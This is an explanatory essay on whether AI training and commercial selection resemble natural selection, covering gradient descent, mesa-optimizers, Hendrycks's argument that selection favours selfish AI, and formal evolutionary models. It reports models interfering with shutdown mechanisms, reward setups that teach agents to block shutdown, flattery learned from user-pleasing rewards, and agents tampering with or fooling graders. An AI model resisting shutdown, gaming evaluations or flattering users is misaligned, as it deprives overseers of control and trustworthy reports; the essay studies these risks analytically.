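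| Source of information | The calculated slope of the loss | A comparison of two losses | Births and deaths |
| Does anything reproduce? | No | Yes, but the procedure makes the copies | Yes, organisms reproduce themselves |

Gradient descent does not meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because it has no population and no offspring. The mutant procedure, which keeps the version of a network with the lowest loss, comes closer, but it is a form of breeder selection because an engineer chose the criterion for survival. A mutant that could make a hundred copies of itself would be no more likely to be kept unless it also had the lowest loss. In nature there is no separate loss, and variants spread only by leaving copies.

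The processes also differ in how much information they gain from each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare them in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection could add only a few bits of information to the human genome per generation, and everything it added had to fit into about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates, for every batch of text, how a small change to each weight would have altered the network's predictions. Random mutation would work poorly in a large network, because a random change to a billion weights is almost at right angles to the best direction, so nearly all of it is wasted.

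### Mathematical links between the two

Despite these differences, the two procedures can produce the same network. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple kind of mutation that adds a small random amount to every weight. Their procedure accepts every mutation that lowers the loss, and accepts one that raises the loss by Δ*L* with probability e^(−βΔ*L*), so a larger β makes harmful mutations less likely to be accepted. When the typical mutation size σ is very small, the weights move on average exactly as they would under gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. Individual runs also contain random noise, which cancels out over many runs.

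The result changes slightly if the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, as in the example with θ. At θ = 0, it rejects the half of tiny mutations that go left and keeps the half that go right, so the average move is about 0.4σ to the right. The average move still points downhill, but its length no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version by training a network with 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent, and a deeper network with 7,489 weights behaved the same way.

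The match does not require a population, since one network and its latest mutant are enough. But it breaks down when mutations are large, and it does not extend to more elaborate methods in which networks communicate or change their wiring. Animals, which mix their genes and compete with one another, are even further from the case the proof covers.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, takes a more general approach and writes natural selection and most learning algorithms as a single equation:

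Δθ = *Mf* + *b* + ξ

The force *f* is the slope of performance, and *M* determines how far a given force moves θ. The bias *b* covers other contributions such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, and ξ is random noise. In the gradient descent example, performance is the negative of the loss, so *f* is 6, *M* is 0.1, and θ moves by 0.6.

In natural selection, *M* is the amount of variation in the population. In the beetle example, green and brown beetles start out equally common, and the green ones are 10 per cent fitter. If green counts as 1 and brown as 0, the variance in colour is 0.25, and the slope of relative fitness with respect to colour is about 0.095. Multiplying the two gives 0.024, so green beetles increase from 50 to 52.4 per cent of the population in one generation. If all the beetles were the same colour, selection could not change the population's colour,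 just as gradient descent with a step size of zero could not change a network's weights.

Frank presents the equation as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. It works for any measure of performance, so it can't predict which motives, if any, a trained network will have. The correspondence that Whitelam and colleagues found doesn't predict this either, but it counts against the common assumption that selection itself makes a network selfish. If mutation and gradient descent produce the same weights, they also produce the same behaviour and motives. Any selfishness would then have to come from what the loss measures or from the data.

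### Is training like evolution or like a lifetime of learning?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) made the analogy with evolution prominent in AI safety. The paper uses "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that searches among possible plans for the ones that best achieve some goal, and "base optimizer" for the training procedure that produced it. The network's goal can differ from the one used to score it in training, because training checks only whether the network performs well.

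The paper illustrates this with an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will skilfully find its way to the red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy in which evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. Natural selection favours genes that leave copies, but people generally don't care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call this "an evocative analogy" and do not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny, but they regard it as, to some extent, proof that such a mismatch can happen.

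Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy much more weight. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of their book's supplement, they explain the mismatch by the order in which abilities evolved. Squirrels had to store nuts long before any squirrel could understand winter, so they evolved an urge to hoard rather than a plan to leave descendants. Human ancestors similarly evolved a taste for sugar rather than a concept of nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to take similar shortcuts. They suggest that rewarding chatbots for answers that pleased users produced something like a basic impulse to flatter, which can seriously harm users at risk of psychosis.

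Byrnes maps the analogy differently in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He compares the human genome to the code that engineers write for training, a lifetime's learning to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the finished network. The engineers take the role of evolution because they design the learning rule and the rewards. To support this, he points out that people invented every well-known learning algorithm, whereas under the evolution analogy an automated search would have to discover one that nobody understood.

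Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, developed this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of people's control over them, but he also discusses goals. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. When the person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for whatever was passed on through culture. No sensible developer would train AI by running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the learning rule.

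Pope also denies that modern people are an example of a trained system in an unfamiliar environment. Someone born today learns in modern surroundings from birth, so ancient and modern humans are the products of different training runs. In the maze example, this is like training one agent with red doors and another with blue doors, and finding that they behave differently. That difference doesn't show how an agent that has only seen red doors would behave when it meets a blue one.

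Pope concludes that people should stop citing evolution altogether once they understand what caused the human outcome and see that AI lacks that cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, answered in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that almost no historical comparison would pass this test. That is a fair objection to Pope's conclusion, but the analogy with evolution is still weaker evidence when its main mechanism is missing from AI.

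The taste for sugar is a better counterexample to Pope's argument. Babies like sweetness before they have learned much about food, so the preference comes from the genome, and learning in a modern environment has not replaced it. Byrnes could accept this and still say that it resembles a badly designed reward more than a network that learned the wrong goal. But learning within a lifetime can also produce goals that differ from the rewards that shaped them. For example, parents buy life insurance even though it pays out only after they die, when they can't enjoy it. Both mappings therefore allow for mismatched goals, and the dispute is mostly over how large the mismatch will be and whether developers can correct it.

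Byrnes and Pope compare training to learning in a brain, which matches the mechanism better than a comparison to natural selection. Gradient descent adjusts the network's own connections, as learning does in a brain, while natural selection could only adjust the genome that helps to build a brain. Today's language models are highly capable even though their weights normally stay fixed during use, which counts against Byrnes's expectation that a very capable AI would probably have to keep learning while it worked.

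Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the processes differ and use the difference to argue that AI won't acquire human kindness. In their account, the human genome was too small to encode every case in which lying is advantageous, so natural selection sometimes produced people who really care about honesty. Gradient descent can encode far more special cases, so it could produce honest-looking behaviour without the motive. This argument is in tension with their examples of squirrels and sugar. Evolution gave animals crude urges instead of a concept of fitness also because their genomes were small and their brains simple, whereas a language model has usually read a great deal about helpfulness before anyone rewards it for being helpful.

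Their argument about flattery still holds despite this objection, because it depends on what the reward measures. If people reward the answers they like, a network can get the same score for seeming helpful as for being helpful, even if it understands both ideas perfectly. But because people chose that reward and could choose another, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, compares training to animal breeding rather than natural selection.

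### Mismatched goals need not be selfish

When the analogy with evolution works, it predicts that a trained system's goals will differ from its training target, but not that they will be selfish. For humans, the target was the propagation of genes. People depart from it in ways that serve their genes less, such as using contraception or devoting their lives to a friend or a cause.

Training a neural network has a different target from natural selection, such as accurate prediction or answers that people like. If training misses that target, the system might end up caring about red objects, compliments or its own survival, and the analogy with evolution gives no reason to expect survival more than the other two. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it either. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they predict that AI systems will have goals that look weird and pointless to people, and that pursuing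 those goals will cause human extinction as a side effect.

Evolution has no goals, as *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, so nobody can literally disobey it. The argument about mismatch can be restated without goals by treating fitness as a kind of training score, but even then it supports only the claim that the score and the resulting motives can differ. Selection among finished AI systems could favour selfish behaviour, but that process is separate from training and the argument for it is different.

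### Drexler's account of what training selects

In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that training does not produce survival drives by default. Every living animal descends from an unbroken chain of organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so whatever else evolution produced had to be compatible with self-preservation. AI development also involves selection. Gradient descent favours weights that reduce the loss, and engineers favour network designs, training methods and data that lead to useful systems. Neither kind of selection is based on how long a system lasts.

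In the one-parameter example, the loss depends only on the distance between θ and 3, and has no term for whether the current value of θ survives. Gradient descent replaces that value at every step. Even a poor value is useful because the next step starts from it, whereas an organism that dies without offspring passes no genes to later generations.

Drexler adds that an AI system has much less need than an animal to preserve itself. Engineers can copy it, update it from outside and start it only when someone needs it. Several robots can pool what they learn in a shared set of weights, so knowledge accumulates without any one robot having to survive. He calls the usual result "responsive agency", meaning that the system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role.

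He accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of human writing and some design choices can lead AI systems to behave in self-preserving ways. He calls this behaviour contingent, because it depends on conditions that developers can change, and contrasts it with the foundational drives of organisms. The distinction is useful, but it does not settle how common such behaviour will be. Self-preserving behaviour could be widespread without being inevitable if most commercially valuable training created the right conditions for it.

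A more direct challenge to Drexler is that training selects among patterns of thinking inside the network, as Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). A pattern gains influence over how the finished network behaves if it leads to high-scoring actions, and loses influence if it leads to low-scoring ones. In this limited sense training does favour whatever persists through it, much as natural selection favours genes that get copied.

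However, persisting through training doesn't require a wish to persist. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen divides the motives that would do best in training into three groups. A coding agent might want high scores or influence for their own sake. It might want influence as a means to some later end, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a mixture of other motives, such as liking tidy code and passing tests, that happen to produce the highest-scoring behaviour. All three agents could write the same program and receive the same score, in which case training would not favour any of them over the others. Mallen's model therefore shows that a motive to stay in operation could survive training, but not that training would create one.

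### When rewards depend on staying in operation

Drexler's point about the objective is easiest to accept for a network that predicts the next word, since its predictions can't affect whether it keeps running. It is harder to accept for an agent that works on a task for hours and is rewarded only if it finishes. The reward still isn't for surviving, but the agent gets no reward if someone stops it halfway.

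Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and always finishes unless something stops it. In one of every ten training episodes, a message announces that the agent will be shut down early, which it can block. If it always complies, its average reward is 0.9, and if it always blocks the shutdown, its average is 1. Reinforcement learning would teach the agent to block shutdowns, although nobody intended this. Developers could remove this incentive by giving the agent the full reward for stopping when told to.

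If such messages never appear in training, both agents average 1 and the reward does not favour either. The agent may still have learned a general habit of getting round whatever interrupts its work, such as a missing file or a failed command, and might treat a shutdown message as another obstacle. That would be a mismatched goal, like seeking red things instead of doors. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, researchers at Google DeepMind, proved that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that learns some goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown when it first gets the choice. The proof assumes that the agent pursues a goal, which Drexler says is taken for granted in many discussions of AI.

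The deeper disagreement is over what reward does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others, describes reinforcement learning as training an AI to maximise the future reward it expects. A system that did this would have a reason to keep running, since it would receive no reward after being shut down. Drexler replies that rewards change the weights during training and are not something the system collects. In his example, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Either description could be true of a particular network, because a high score in training is compatible with both.

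According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. But those models were answering questionnaires, and their training rewarded replies in conversation rather than the completion of long tasks. The finding therefore supports an effect of reinforcement learning in general more than the specific argument about staying in operation.

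Experiments by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, fit the specific argument better. Some recent models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a list of maths problems. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that reinforcement learning on maths and coding tasks was partly responsible. This is plausible because such training rewards correct solutions, and a shutdown would have stopped the models from producing them. But the experiment does not establish this explanation, because it compared finished models that differ in many ways besides their training on maths. A stronger test would train two copies of one model on the same long tasks with interruptions, let only one copy block them, and then compare how the two respond to an unfamiliar shutdown request.

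In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes a follow-up at Google DeepMind that gives a clue to what the models had learned. The researchers told three leading models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them, and that they would be wiped out. The models stopped resisting. One would expect this of the warehouse robot that stays in operation only to deliver its parcels, but not of a system with a survival drive.

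## The argument that selection among AI systems favours selfish ones

Training adjusts one network at a time, but selection can also act on finished systems. Companies release many of them, customers keep some and drop others, and developers build new systems on the ones that did well. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this process will tend to produce AI systems that act against human interests, even if no engineer wants such systems. The paper develops a claim that Sutskever made in one sentence.

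### The steps of the argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ in their goals, abilities and constraints.
2. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy, adapt or imitate what already works.
3. Some systems will spread faster than others because of these differences.
4. Competition between companies and between countries will weaken safety measures, so people will have less and less say over which traits spread.
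5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the conditions that make altruism pay in nature will mostly be missing between AI systems and people.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to behave selfishly towards people.

Hendrycks illustrates this with companies that give their agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when this is profitable and nobody will notice. Its company earns more, so other companies copy the rule. A company that went back to the strict rule would lose business. This last claim, step 4 of the argument, is an empirical one about markets, and it has some clear exceptions. Airlines, for example, compete hard and have become much safer.

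### Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation

Steps 1 to 3 are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. They are easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that do, including car designs, musical genres and legal systems, and he describes how web browsers evolved from Mosaic to Chrome as users abandoned the slower ones. None of these threatens humanity, but he thinks AI could, because AI systems can act on their own, compete with people and perhaps eventually manage without them. The first three steps show only that selection will happen, so the argument that it is dangerous depends on steps 4 and 5.

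Hendrycks also appeals to an equation that George Price, an American population geneticist, published in 1970:

change in mean trait = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*·Δ*z*)] / mean *w*

Here *z* is any measurable trait of an individual, and *w* is the individual's fitness, counted in copies or descendants. Mean *w* is the population's average fitness. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. Δ*z* is the average *z* of an individual's descendants minus the individual's own *z*. E(*w*·Δ*z*) is the average across individuals of Δ*z* multiplied by fitness, so individuals with more descendants count for more.

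In an imaginary population of AI agents, half are easy to switch off (*z* = 0) and half are hard to switch off (*z* = 1). The easy ones leave one copy each, while the hard ones leave 1.5 on average because customers tend to keep paying for what they can't easily remove. Mean fitness is 1.25 and the covariance between fitness and *z* is 0.125, so the first part of the equation gives 0.125 / 1.25 = 0.1. If copies are exact, the agents that are hard to switch off rise from 50 to 60 per cent of the population in one generation.

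Suppose that developers fix a third of the hard agents' copies before release. Δ*z* then averages −1/3 for the hard agents and 0 for the easy ones, so E(*w*·Δ*z*) is −0.25 and the second part of the equation is −0.2. The total change is −0.1. The hard agents fall to 40 per cent of the population, even though they still leave more copies than the easy ones.

The equation follows from the definition of an average, so it applies to AI agents as well as organisms. For the same reason, it can't predict which traits will spread. If *z* stood for honesty and honest systems won more customers, the covariance would be positive and honesty would spread. Hendrycks writes that Lewontin's conditions turn the risk from AI into a question of degree, but they do this only for selection. He has to establish separately, in step 5, that selfishness in particular will raise fitness.

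In an appendix he adopts a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help cause the difference in fitness, and it must pass to later generations without a systematic bias. An assistant that comes preinstalled on a popular phone will spread whatever its character, so its success is weak evidence about which character traits selection favours. Safety training is a systematic bias, since it pushes each new generation in the same direction, as the developers' repairs do in the example. Step 4 amounts to a prediction that this push will be too weak.

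### From selfish behaviour to selfish motives

Hendrycks defines selfishness as "egoistic or nepotistic behavior which increases propagation, often at the expense of others". He says this requires no selfish intent. For example, an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless may not even know what a human is, but it still counts as selfish because employers buy more copies of it and the worker is worse off.

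By this definition, the power loom behaved selfishly towards hand weavers. This usage is harmless as long as nobody concludes that looms had selfish motives. But Hendrycks comes close to such a conclusion about AI in his introduction, where he predicts that the most influential AI agents will be selfish and then explains that "they will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". The job example doesn't support this. A system that replaces a clerk may cooperate perfectly with the clerk's employer, and people made the decision to replace the clerk. A government could help by taxing the employer or retraining the clerk, but neither would be much use against a machine that was hostile to people.

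Hendrycks knows about the ambiguity. In his lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024), he points out that words such as "adaptation" and "deception" apply at several levels, from the survival of a group to a change in one individual's behaviour. In the 2023 paper he treats intentional selfishness as a further and more dangerous possibility. His premises about selection support the prediction about behaviour, but he would need another argument to support a conclusion about motives.

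The paper is also inconsistent about self-preservation. In the main text, Hendrycks says that an AI that does not preserve itself is by definition less likely to propagate. In the appendix, he says that selfishness does not imply self-preservation, since an agent can sometimes spread its information better by sacrificing itself for similar agents. The appendix is right, especially for software. A running copy can shut down when asked without hindering propagation, because the company still has the weights and can start another copy whenever a customer wants one.

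### Sources of altruism

Step 5 has strong support in biology. Darwin wrote that finding a structure in one species that had formed solely for the good of another would destroy his theory. Animals do help each other, though, and Hendrycks examines whether the main explanations for this could also apply between AI systems and people.

Under Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, relatedness must be greater than the ratio of cost to benefit. Hendrycks mistakenly reverses the inequality, but this doesn't affect his conclusion. He argues that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that kinship will make AI systems favour one another.

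In Hamilton's rule, however, *r* depends on how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same heritable trait, not on overall resemblance. For two running copies of the same weights, *r* is 1, so a disposition to sacrifice one copy could spread whenever the other copies gained more than that one lost. This supports Hendrycks's worry about nepotism among copies, but not the idea that a model would favour a rival company's model, which may be no more related to it than a person is.

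Hendrycks makes a similar assumption about group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. He expects AI systems to treat each other as the group and people as outsiders, much as chimpanzees cooperate within a troop and attack other troops. But in steps 3 and 4 the AI systems compete with one another, and the groups that compete today are companies of people and machines. A group of only AI systems would beat these companies only if people had become a net burden. Hendrycks accepts this condition and expects it to hold eventually.

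With reciprocity, one party helps another because it expects a return, either directly or through a good reputation. Hendrycks argues that this will last only while people have something to offer, and observes that people seldom cooperate with ravens. The gap in ability matters less than he suggests, as his own example of coral shows. Single-celled algae live inside the coral, give it as much as 90 per cent of the organic material they make, and get shelter and nutrients in return. Such an exchange can last as long as each side supplies something the other can't get more easily elsewhere. AI systems currently get their electricity, chips and repairs through people, so reciprocity could work now but fail later if they can get these more easily without people.

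The last possibility is that intelligent machines will work out what is right and do it. For this to protect people, Hendrycks says, moral truths would have to exist and be discoverable by reason, they would have to be good for humans, and AI systems would have to act on them. He doubts that anyone should bet on all three. A machine that tried to maximize pleasure, for instance, might replace people with something that used less space and energy. Moral reasoning might still help, but it wouldn't guarantee people's safety. Selection adds a further difficulty, because being right about ethics doesn't get a system copied. Scrupulous systems will become more or less common depending on whether their scruples attract customers or drive them away.

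Hendrycks is more hopeful about better training incentives, an artificial conscience that blocks harmful actions, and alliances of AI systems that keep any one system from seizing power. His prediction applies if people do too little of this.

### The unit of selection

The argument also depends on what is spreading, because selection on different units can favour quite different behaviour. For example, a company can sell more of a product while deleting the weights that ran last year's version, so the product spreads but those weights do not.

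| Unit | How it spreads | What selection might favour |
|---|---|---|
| File of weights | People run more copies of it or build new models from it | Being hard to replace |
| Product | More customers buy it, even as the weights change | Pleasing buyers |
| Prompt or instruction file | Users and agents pass it on, perhaps to other models | Being easy and tempting to share |
| Company | It grows, and others imitate it | Replacing models as soon as better ones exist |

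A model that made itself hard to replace would be a liability to a company that needed to upgrade quickly, so selection among companies could work against selection among model weights.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is the set of individuals that share a heritable way of behaving, such as a family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes between three months and a year. A human generation therefore spans 25 to 120 AI generations, so selection could change AI systems much faster than it changes people.

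Hendrycks prefers to treat information as the unit of selection. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a page from his later textbook (AI Safety Book), argues that organisms may be altruistic towards relatives, but that information has no similar mechanism, so selection on it tends to produce selfish behaviour. This confuses the information with the organism that carries it. Genes are information too, and selection among them produced the honeybee that dies for her hive. Hendrycks uses the same bee in his 2023 paper, where he describes her as both an altruist and a selfish carrier of information. If selection on information can produce a self-sacrificing bee, it could also produce a machine devoted to its users, as long as that devotion gets the information copied.

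### How Darwinian is AI development?

Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions for natural selection can still differ a great deal. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith compares populations along several dimensions, with clear cases at one end and marginal ones at the other. Boudry and Friederich use his scheme to argue that AI development is far from the clear cases.

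Organisms and AI systems differ in how variation arises. Animal and plant cells copy DNA with no more than about one uncorrected error per ten billion base pairs, and these rare errors produce new variants. Computers copy weight files almost perfectly, so a million copies of one model have no differences for selection to act on. New variants appear when someone changes the model or trains another, which may share its predecessor's methods and data but none of its weights.

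AI companies also imitate their rivals' designs and can train models on the output of other models. Animals, by contrast, get nearly all their genes from their parents, so a useful gene stays within a line of descent for a long time. Boudry and Friederich argue that borrowing between developers mixes the lineages and makes selection less effective. Borrowing makes it harder for one lineage to outcompete the others, but it can also help a harmful trait spread. AI companies could copy a technique for keeping users hooked as easily as bacteria of different species swap genes for antibiotic resistance.

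The size of the steps matters because natural selection builds complicated adaptations, such as the eye, from many small improvements. A company can replace a model's whole design in one release, which might erase a selfish strategy that had built up over earlier versions. A capable system might instead think of such a strategy all at once, but then reasoning would have produced it rather than selection.

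Boudry and Friederich emphasise foresight most, and compare AI systems to domesticated animals because of it. Mutations occur without regard to what an organism needs, whereas engineers choose which changes to try and which results to keep. Hendrycks answers that people make these choices under competitive pressure, so nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection. He can use the term that way, but the name doesn't determine which traits will spread. A company under pressure still selects for what it wants, such as profit, so he needs to show that selfish systems are the most profitable.

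On all four dimensions, today's AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, so what selection did to lions is weaker evidence about what it will do to AI systems. AI systems could still end up with harmful traits, since people can select for them deliberately or by mistake.

### Formal models

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in April 2023 that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on Marginal Revolution, he asked for a model that included two simple ideas. The first is that people copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least at first. The second is that people can stop investing in systems that shirk, and can use contracts like those economists study for employers who can't easily observe a worker's effort.

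Hendrycks had considered the first idea. He lists both being useful and merely seeming useful among the traits that help a system spread. But without a model, nobody could tell which of these traits would spread more, or under what conditions, so Cowen's complaint was fair. Several researchers have since built models.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, imagines programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power it receives. Average fitness need not rise, because a program can design worse successors, which can design even worse ones. Harris then assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy that only reproduces itself. Under these assumptions, nearly the whole population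 ends up close to the highest fitness it can reach.

This is good news only if fitness measures the right thing. If a program's fitness is its real capability plus whatever it gains by deceiving its evaluators, the fittest programs will have plenty of both, so selection will favour capable deceivers. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement, but these tests have weaknesses too. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their effort into working out, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

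*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar result. Its simulated models consist of sets of beliefs, and benchmark scores determine which models developers build on. When only these scores count, they rise but the models' values don't improve. The simulation treats beliefs as independent and adds up their effects, which is a large simplification. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses selection to set how much weight an AI system gives to each of several objectives.

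Lo and Zhao come closest to what Cowen asked for. In their model an AI individual either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into its own replication. Helping humanity in general doesn't pay, because a richer human population can support every lineage, including those that did nothing for it. Helping spreads only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them. Let *s* be the probability that people reward a helpful individual, and 1 − *s* the probability that they reward an unhelpful one by mistake. If *r* = 2*s* − 1, and *B* is the size of the reward relative to what an individual normally earns, selection favours helping all the time when

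*rB* ≥ *c*

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with accuracy in place of kinship. Suppose helping uses 10 per cent of an individual's resources and the reward is 20 per cent. If people are right 80 per cent of the time, *rB* is 0.12, which exceeds the 0.10 used in helping, but at 70 per cent accuracy it is only 0.08. Selection can therefore favour helping without kinship between people and machines, so Hendrycks's argument from the absence of kinship is weaker than it looks.

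When rewards are too small to favour helping on their own, selection can still favour it as a form of insurance. An outage or a flaw in shared weights can hit every copy in a lineage at once, and people may restore the helpful ones first. Suppose there are no ordinary rewards, such a failure strikes in 2 per cent of generations, and helping reduces fitness by 10 per cent. If people never make mistakes and AI systems can't recover on their own, selection favours systems that help 20 per cent of the time. It favours no helping at all if people's accuracy falls below about 86 per cent. The same happens, even with perfect accuracy, if AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can. This supports Hendrycks's view that reciprocity will fade as AI systems come to need people less.

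Lo and Zhao assume that unhelpful AI systems harm people, so their model can't be evidence that selection makes AI harmful. It is more informative about how people should respond. Cowen's contracts depend on a machine wanting to be paid, but in this model rewards and penalties work by changing how many copies a system leaves, whether or not it wants anything. Penalties can be too harsh. In one example, people wrongly classify 10 per cent of systems, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent and faking helpfulness reduces it by 15 per cent. Helpful systems do best only if the penalty cuts the growth of systems judged unhelpful by between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, openly unhelpful systems grow fastest, and above it fakers do, because they always pass the check while helpful systems are sometimes misjudged.

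## Selection by breeders and selection without them

Dog breeding meets all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet most breeds are much gentler and more obedient than wolves. Boudry and Friederich base their main objection to Hendrycks on this example. Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which covers breeding, to establish that AI development involves natural selection. However, his forecast of selfishness relies on how selection works in the wild, where no breeder chooses which animals reproduce.

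Hendrycks explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that one theory covers both, but they think the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. In the wild, an instinct for self-preservation raises fitness in almost all circumstances. But people often kill a dog that attacks them, or keep it from breeding. Breeders can thus make the covariance between aggression and fitness in the Price equation negative.

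### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually count animals as domesticated if people control their reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. Under breeder selection, people decide which variants to copy. If animals escape and choose their own mates, they "go feral", and uncontrolled selection takes over. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most still choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are clearly on the domesticated side. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by making varied copies of itself that competed with other models.

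Breeders also chose the cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so although the genes for them are selfish in Dawkins's sense, it doesn't follow that spaniels are selfish.

Boudry and Friederich also warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Breeders deliberately made some dogs aggressive, and an army that copied only its most lethal AI systems would be domesticating them too. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined the military walling off a factory and letting millions of robots fight for control of it, with the winners reproducing. People set up this contest but give up choosing which robots reproduce, and Boudry and Friederich would expect it to produce robots that seek dominance and resist being switched off.

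### Selecting one trait and getting another

Breeders do not always know what they are selecting. In the 1960s American breeders developed a potato called Lenape, which made excellent crisps. It also contained high levels of natural toxins, and its developers withdrew it in 1970.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced a similar side effect with language models. They set up groups of twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 a round for submitting any answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers took the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents, had the same model rewrite it,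 and gave the new version to a replacement agent.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right four times out of five to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. An agent that wrote the starting average of 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average use fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent because the model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. Some of the later prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". When the researchers instead removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67 per cent, so rewriting the prompts did not by itself cause the fall in accuracy.

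Nobody told the agents how the market worked, and they had no feedback or memory, so they can't have cut corners on purpose. Their behaviour was still selfish in the evolutionary sense, since the short answers that kept them in the market would have given customers wrong results. The researchers controlled reproduction throughout, so the agents count as domesticated under Boudry and Friederich's test. Controlling which systems get copied therefore doesn't guarantee control over all their traits. The experiment is a poor forecast of real markets, though, because most customers would notice if nine out of ten sums were wrong.

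### How much control breeders need

Even breeders who know exactly which trait to remove will miss some cases. As in the example with the Price equation, suppose that customers put off replacing half of a population of AI systems, this time because these systems make it hard to transfer data to a successor. If these resisters leave 1.2 copies each and the others leave 1.0, the resisters' share rises in one generation from 50 per cent to 1.2/2.2, or 54.5 per cent. If breeders instead allow resisters only half as many copies as the others, their share falls to 0.5/1.5, or 33.3 per cent.

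Breeders can stop resistance from spreading with much less effort than that. Let resisters leave 1 + *s* copies for every copy that the others leave, and let breeders catch and remove a fraction *f* of the resisters' copies. The resisters' share stays level when

(1 + *s*)(1 − *f*) = 1

which gives *f* = *s*/(1 + *s*). In this example *s* is 0.2, so breeders need to catch one resister in six. If they catch more than that, resistance becomes rarer even though most resisters escape.

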